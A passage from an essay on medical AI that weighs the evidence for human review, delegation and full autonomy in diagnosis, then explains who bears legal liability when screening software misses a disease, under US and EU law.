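Keeping the two judgments separate takes more time. Amoei and colleagues would send every disagreement to an independent second clinician. In their example, a second clinician would review at least 140 of the 1,000 cases, and the first clinician would make a full diagnosis in all 1,000. A hospital that bought the AI to save labour would need more labour than it did without the AI.

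### AI alone, clinicians alone and both together

The evidence that a clinician with AI does better than either alone is weak. They should do better together if human review works as well as people hope. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis, which found that teams of clinicians and language models did not reliably outperform the better of the two.

Some clinicians do worse with AI than alone. *Beyond autonomy* describes a 2024 study in which the diagnostic accuracy of highly skilled clinicians fell by almost half when they used AI, because they gave up correct judgments when the software disagreed. The size of the fall depends on how often the AI was wrong in the cases the researchers chose, so a fall that large is unlikely to be typical.

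Comparisons of AI alone with clinicians alone have sometimes favoured the AI, but often under artificial conditions. *Beyond autonomy* gives the example of AMIE, a Google system that did better than primary-care physicians on 30 of 32 measures of diagnostic conversation. The conversations involved no real patients and had no time limit, and they took place entirely in text, so the physicians could not examine the patient as they could have in a clinic.

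Dividing the cases between AI and clinicians may work better than having both review every case. Jia and colleagues cite a study in which the AI reported only the images it classified as normal with high confidence, and radiologists read all the others. Sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than for radiologists working alone, and specificity was 1.0 point higher, although one usually improves at the expense of the other. The radiologists also received a warning if they cleared an image in which the AI had detected a lesion with high confidence. Because the warning came after they had formed their own opinion, it could catch some of their misses with less risk of automation bias.

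### Review every case, some cases or none

The Utah board's letter draws on clinical experience to argue for human review of every patient. Evidence that people and AI make different mistakes also supports such review, as does the fact that Utah's physicians wanted more information for 9% of recommended renewals. Gershenson goes further and argues that this supervision may always be necessary, although a reviewer adds much less when she has only the information the software had. Review also requires enough clinicians, because a physician who has a few seconds for each renewal is unlikely to catch much.

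Jia and colleagues argue for delegating only some patients to the AI. Besides the software's confidence, they would consider the type of task, the patient's history, the consequences of a wrong answer, and the known weaknesses of both the software and the clinicians. For example, pathologists who examine bowel biopsies make many of their errors when they classify one kind of polyp or grade abnormal cells within a polyp, so the AI's opinion might help them with those tasks. If a patient's history makes a normal result hard to believe, a pathologist rather than the software would examine the biopsy.

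Most of the evidence for delegation comes from simulations with old cases, including the simulations of CoDoC. Jia and colleagues have proposed a scheme for bowel biopsies but haven't shown that it improves patients' care. Delegation lets a hospital use its clinicians' time where a second opinion is most likely to change the result, but it doesn't prevent confident errors.

Full autonomy within a narrow task has the most direct evidence, at least for retinal screening. The IDx-DR trial compared the software's own output with a reference standard, so the result doesn't depend on how a reviewer would have behaved. The ACCESS trial showed that autonomous screening can reach many more patients than ordinary referral. Even *Beyond autonomy*, which argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors, accepts autonomy for low-risk, high-volume tasks such as clearing normal chest X-rays.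 Whether clearing X-rays is low-risk depends on how many cancers the software misses.

This evidence doesn't carry over to other tasks. One of Doctronic's founders told Politico that its system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. The company's proposal to Utah relies on a study of 500 urgent-care cases that both founders co-wrote. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The study measured agreement with clinicians, who may have been wrong, and it covered new complaints, not renewals of long-term drugs. The second phase in Utah would be a more relevant test, because the system would act first and a physician would still check every renewal.

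Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, supports pilots like Utah's because they can show which tasks are safe to hand over to AI. He also told The Spokesman-Review that at some point people will trust AI too much, and that some patients will probably die as a result.

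## Who answers for an error

If Wachter is right about those deaths, some of the families will sue. The man with moderate retinopathy, whom the software wrongly cleared, makes a simpler case to follow. Suppose he returns for his next photograph eighteen months later and has by then permanently lost part of his sight. In the United States he could sue his family doctor, the clinic and the software's maker, but he would have to prove something different in each claim:

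| Defendant | Claim | What he has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Malpractice | The doctor departed from medical custom or acted unreasonably |
| Clinic | Negligence | The staff were careless, or the clinic ran the screening badly |
| Maker | Negligence | The maker designed or tested the software carelessly |
| Maker | Product liability | The software was defective, however careful the maker was |

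In every claim he also has to prove that the mistake caused his loss of sight.

### The doctor and the clinic

A doctor who uses AI can be in any of eight situations, depending on whether the software's advice is correct, whether it matches standard care and whether the doctor follows it. Saenz and colleagues report that legal scholars expect liability in only two of them: when the doctor rejects correct advice that matches standard care, and when the doctor follows wrong advice that departs from it. Even in the second situation, mock jurors often sided with the doctor.

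The man's case is probably neither. The software was wrong, but a repeat check in twelve months is ordinary advice for someone with no visible retinopathy, and his doctor followed it. Autonomous retinal screening is also part of the American Diabetes Association's standards of care, as Abramoff and colleagues point out, so it would be hard to argue that using it was careless.

The eight situations assume a doctor who weighs the software's advice, and here nobody did. The doctor and the clinic still have to check that the man fits the software's intended use, refer him if he complains of blurred vision, and call him back on time. He came back six months late. If the clinic never sent a reminder, he may have a stronger claim over that than over the software's mistake.

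Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may eventually include AI, in which case a doctor could be negligent for not using it.

Some legal theorists want to make hospitals responsible for the software they use. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) describes two ways to do this. A court could treat the software like an employee, whose negligence the hospital already has to answer for, or it could hold that a hospital can't delegate its duty of care to a machine. Either way, the patient could sue an organisation that can afford to pay, and the hospital would have a reason to check the software. But Iong warns that hospitals might avoid useful software or spend too much on monitoring it.

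### Foreseeable harm and reasonable care

Saenz and colleagues note that a maker can be negligent if it ignores good practice, for example by testing the software on data it also used for training.

The maker can hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable. After a trial in which the software missed about 13% of diseased patients, the maker knows that the software will miss thousands more and that some of them will lose sight. But foreseeable harm is not enough to prove negligence, because if it were, nobody could sell a diagnostic test. The patient also has to show that the maker failed to take a reasonable precaution.

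Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for this in a 1947 case about a barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B<P\times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ is the size of that harm. American courts don't apply the formula mechanically, but it shows how the argument works.

Suppose a maker's software clears a million chest X-rays and, because of a shortcut, misses collapsed lungs in 10 patients. At $1 million per patient, the harm totals $10 million. The maker could have found the shortcut before release by spending $20,000 to label the chest drains in its test images, so under Hand's formula it was negligent to skip that step. Having radiologists reread all million films at $20 each would also have prevented the harm, but the maker was not negligent in skipping this because it would have cost $20 million.

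For negligence, predicting what kinds of error will occur matters more than predicting how many. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described the problem with chest drains in 2019, so a company that releases software for collapsed lungs today can hardly argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

### Whether an expected miss is a defect

In a product liability claim, the maker's care is no defence if the product was defective. Under American law, the defect can be in the product's manufacturing, design or warnings.

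A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked part. Every copy of a locked model is the same, so a miss will rarely count as a manufacturing defect.

In many states, a patient has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk in order to prove a design defect. The man could argue that the maker should have set a lower cut-off, which would have flagged him. The imaginary system screens 10,000 people, with 100 misses and 900 false alarms. If a lower cut-off gave 60 misses and 2,700 false alarms, the system would send 45 more healthy people to a specialist for every extra patient it found. A jury could easily consider the original cut-off reasonable.

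The man has a much better argument if a different model would have found his disease without more false alarms. D'Amour's experiments suggest that one more test might have identified a sounder model with the same score, and he could cite that model as the alternative design.

A claim about warnings would concern what the maker disclosed. American makers of drugs and devices can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass on what matters. This rule is poorly suited to cases where no doctor interprets the result. If the man had known that the software misses about one diseased patient in eight, he might have kept his appointment with an ophthalmologist.

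Courts would also have to choose a standard of comparison. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA's August paper suggests asking whether a device performs at least as well as a reference clinician, but it's unclear how this would fit with legal liability. A court judges a doctor on the case in front of it, and a specialist isn't negligent for overlooking something most colleagues would also overlook. Software could make fewer mistakes than specialists overall and still miss a large haemorrhage that none of them would. The patient would lose if the court compared overall error rates, but win if it compared the software's reading of his photographs with a specialist's.

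The choice of standard matters less when software fails mostly on cases that specialists also get wrong, as in the study of Indigenous Australians, because patients in such cases would probably lose under either standard.

### Proving that the fault caused the harm

The man has to prove that the maker's fault caused the miss and that the miss caused his loss of sight. The usual test is whether each is more likely than not.

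Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients like him lose sight if the software misses their disease, compared with 8 of every 100 whose doctors refer them in time. If $r_1$ and $r_0$ are those two risks, the chance that the miss caused his loss is:

$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1}=\frac{20-8}{20}=60\%$$

This assumes that a timely referral never makes anyone's sight worse. At 60%, he wins on this point. If 12 of the 100 would have lost their sight anyway, the chance is 40% and he loses, even though the misses still blind 8 people in every 100. Some American states and some countries, including France, soften this rule by compensating patients for the lost chance of a better outcome.

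Proving that the fault caused a particular miss raises the same problem. Suppose careless testing left the software with a miss rate of 20%, when a careful maker would have achieved 13%. Of 200 misses among 1,000 diseased patients, 130 would have happened anyway, so each missed patient can show only a 35% chance that the carelessness made the difference. If statistics are the only evidence, all 200 lose their claims and the maker pays nothing for the 70 extra misses. If the miss rate had been 30%, the chance would be 57%, and all 300 missed patients could win, including the 130 whom careful software would also have missed.

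Nobody can explain the network's reasons, but the evidence of what caused the miss may still be better than it would be for a doctor, whose judgment can't be corrected and rerun. An expert can run a corrected version of the software on the man's stored photographs. If the old version clears them and the corrected one flags them, the fault probably caused the miss.

Chance affects what a model learns, so one corrected version might flag him by luck. The expert could train 20 versions with the fault and 20 without it. If 4 of the versions with the fault flag the man's photographs and 18 of those without it do, the case is strong. But the expert would need the maker's data and code, and the clinic must have kept the photographs and recorded the software version.

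Tracing an error is harder with a language model, which may answer the same question differently the next time. The supplier may also have withdrawn the version the patient used. According to Mondaq, makers often know little about the foundation models inside their products, so it can be hard to attribute an error to the device itself.

### How FDA authorisation affects a claim

SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When Clinical AI Causes Patient Harm* warns that federal law can block product liability claims over FDA-regulated AI. Whether it does depends heavily on how the device reached the market. Federal law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and a successful lawsuit under state law can amount to such a requirement.

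| Route to market | Effect on claims against the maker |
|---|---|
| Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices | Blocks most claims, unless the maker broke federal rules (*Riegel v. Medtronic*, 2008) |
| 510(k) clearance, for devices similar to one already on sale | Leaves most claims open (*Medtronic v. Lohr*, 1996) |
| De Novo authorisation, for new kinds of device with moderate risk | The Supreme Court hasn't ruled |

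The Supreme Court distinguished premarket approval from 510(k) clearance because approval involves a detailed review of a device's safety, while clearance mainly establishes that the device is equivalent to an existing one.

The FDA authorised LumineticsCore through the De Novo route and, in doing so, set special controls for retinal diagnostic software, including requirements for clinical testing. A maker could argue that these are federal requirements specific to the device and that a jury can't add to them. The patient could reply that the controls leave most of the design to the maker. Later products of the same type, such as AEYE-DS, have to meet the same controls, so their makers could try the same argument.

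Device makers in the FDA's TEMPO pilot would probably find it harder to argue that federal requirements override state law, because their devices can reach patients without being authorised for the uses in the pilot.

Federal law protects only the maker here. The man could still sue his doctor for malpractice, so strong protection for makers would leave him with a claim against the people who had the least influence over the software's answer.

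### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Software already on sale by then stays under the old rules. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date, and a patient sues under that national law.

The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, which is still an open question in much of the United States. The maker is liable for a defect even if it was careful, and it can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, which could matter for a missed cancer.

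A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider several circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. If its purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so. A screening device arguably has that purpose, as a smoke alarm does. But such a failure is only one of the circumstances, so a missed case doesn't always make the device defective.

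In a 2015 judgment under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that when a group of Boston Scientific pacemakers or defibrillators had an abnormal risk of failure, a court could treat every device in the group as defective, without proof that the patient's own device had the fault. The judgment is a useful guide for software because copies of the same version are even more alike than pacemakers, so evidence about one version should apply to everyone who used it. But the judgment concerned an abnormal risk. If the maker accurately forecast a 13% miss rate and regulators accepted it, a patient would need another reason to call the software defective.

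The directive helps patients most with evidence. Once a patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

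The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that what he must prove is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. They may not help a patient who can show only a 35% chance that the fault caused the miss, since he must still show that a causal link is likely.

The maker may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. (Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances, and many American states have a similar limit for risks that nobody could have known about.) The maker's own ignorance isn't enough. Developers could have found the shortcuts in the COVID-19 models by swapping markers between images, so those faults were discoverable even if nobody had looked. The maker has a better defence when the error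 involves a scanner that didn't exist at release. But the directive also counts knowledge that became available while the product remained under the maker's control, so a maker that still updates its software may have to answer for what it could have learned since release.

This regime doesn't cover claims against a clinic that only used the software. Patients must bring those claims under their country's ordinary negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, including against organisations that use AI, but it has since withdrawn the proposal.

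The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Iong notes that it classes most medical AI as high-risk and requires human oversight. The maker has to design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it, but a person doesn't have to approve every result. A hospital could oversee ChestLink with audits and a named person who can switch it off. The 2026 amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, a patient who wants the court to presume a defect would have to rely on a breach of other rules, such as medical device rules.

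### Makers who accept liability

Abramoff and colleagues propose a simpler answer, that the developer of an autonomous system should assume medical liability for it. American Medical Association (AMA) policy has taken a similar position since 2019 and also says developers should carry insurance. The reasoning is that the developer has the most control over the software's mistakes, while the family doctor using it may be unable to read a retina.

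A maker's promise to accept liability could mean that it will pay every patient whose condition the software misses, or only that it will take the doctor's place as the defendant and pay if the patient proves negligence. A patient would much prefer the first, but medical liability usually works like the second.

The AMA's House of Delegates adopted a further policy on 9 November 2026. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the policy places liability on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. The hardest question is still open, which is who is liable for a miss at the expected rate, since such a miss may not come from a defect.

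The policy also calls for laws to protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its advice. Such laws could leave some injured patients with no one to sue. Suppose the software correctly flags the man, but his doctor dismisses the result and he loses his sight. He has no claim against the maker because the software worked, and a broadly written law could stop him from suing the doctor too.

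Moving liability to makers would benefit the AMA's members, but the association's other recent proposals spread responsibility more widely. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026) describes a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendor contracts, which make hospitals cover the vendor's legal losses. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes separate guidance for AI that performs clinical functions. That guidance recommends assigning accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

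Those criteria work well in some cases. If a clinic runs the software on patients with blurred vision, against the instructions, the clinic has both the control and the knowledge. If a supplier changes a language model without telling anyone, only the supplier knows about the change. The criteria are harder to apply when a clinic buys a new camera that the instructions neither approve nor forbid, because the clinic chooses the camera but the maker knows how sensitive the software is to a change of camera. The maker could avoid this dispute by having the software reject images from untested cameras.

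Vaidya reported in October 2026 that healthcare providers had asked the FDA to hold makers responsible for generative AI devices. Granting that request wouldn't settle who pays for an injury, because the FDA can require makers to test and monitor their products, but courts and legislatures decide who compensates a patient. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the FDA's proposed file on foundation models would leave the sponsoring company responsible for showing that a device is safe and effective, even if another company built the model.

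### Contracts and insurance

Saenz and colleagues expect makers to limit their financial exposure by buying insurance, capping their total liability to a hospital and asking the hospital to indemnify them when its staff are at fault. In the US, these terms can leave a hospital with much of the cost of settling with a patient, regardless of what the maker's marketing promised.

Here is a rough estimate, with invented numbers, of what paying for every harmful miss might cost. A maker screens a million people, of whom 10% have the disease, and misses 13% of those, or 13,000 people. If 1% of those missed lose sight that a timely referral would have saved, 130 patients are injured. Paying each of them $500,000 would cost $65 million, or $65 per screening. That could easily exceed what the clinic pays for the test.

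Insurers can use the forecast error rate to calculate a premium, but they also have to allow for a bad year. An insurer that covers thousands of doctors can expect most of their mistakes to be unrelated, whereas a fault in a maker's software causes the same mistakes wherever the software runs. One fault that tripled the misses would raise the bill to $195 million. A start-up that had promised to accept liability could go bankrupt long before it had paid everyone, and the remaining claimants could then collect only what its insurance covered.

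### What courts have decided so far

Saenz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that only lawsuits would bring real clarity about liability. American courts have since had little chance to clarify it for autonomous diagnosis, and the closest cases concern other kinds of software.

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court ruled that an algorithm used to help decide whether to release defendants before trial wasn't a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over a chatbot after her teenage son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the app's design go ahead in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

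Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations with TruDi have also sued, according to Reuters, but that system is assistive.

None of these cases concerned an autonomous diagnostic device. The scarcity of such cases, like the lack of incident reports, is little evidence of how safe the devices are.

Congress could settle some of these questions sooner. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that some Democrats in the incoming Congress plan to clarify when technology companies are liable for harmful AI output.

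### Whether liability makes errors rarer

Experience with doctors gives little reason to expect liability to reduce errors. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies and concluded that most had found no significant link between greater risk of liability and better care. One likely reason is that few injured patients sue. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospitals in the 1980s, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim.

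Liability might influence a software company more than it does a doctor. A doctor who loses a lawsuit can try to be more careful, but a company can correct the fault for every clinic at once. The company also sees far more cases, so it can judge whether a precaution would save more than it costs.

But a company responds to the claims it expects, and most misses never lead to a claim. If only 2% of the injured patients in the insurance example claimed, the company's cost would fall from $65 per screening to $1.30. If it used Hand's formula to decide how much to spend on prevention, it would then spend a fiftieth of what it should. It might also avoid looking for its own mistakes, since a thorough audit would produce evidence for the patients' lawyers.

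Liability can also push a company toward the wrong kind of caution. A patient whose disease the software misses may sue, but a healthy person sent to a specialist unnecessarily almost never does. A maker that worried only about lawsuits would choose the lower cut-off in the earlier example, even if the 1,800 extra false alarms lengthened the waiting list. It would also have the software reject more photographs, because the clinic has to deal with the patients who get no result.

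A compensation fund could pay patients like this man without a lawsuit. Denmark, Sweden and New Zealand already compensate many medical injuries without proof of negligence. But if every maker paid the same fee for each screening, a careless maker would pay no more than a careful one. The fund, or a private insurer, could base each maker's fee on random audits of cleared patients. The maker would then pay for its misses whether or not the patients found out, and it could lower its fee by missing fewer cases.
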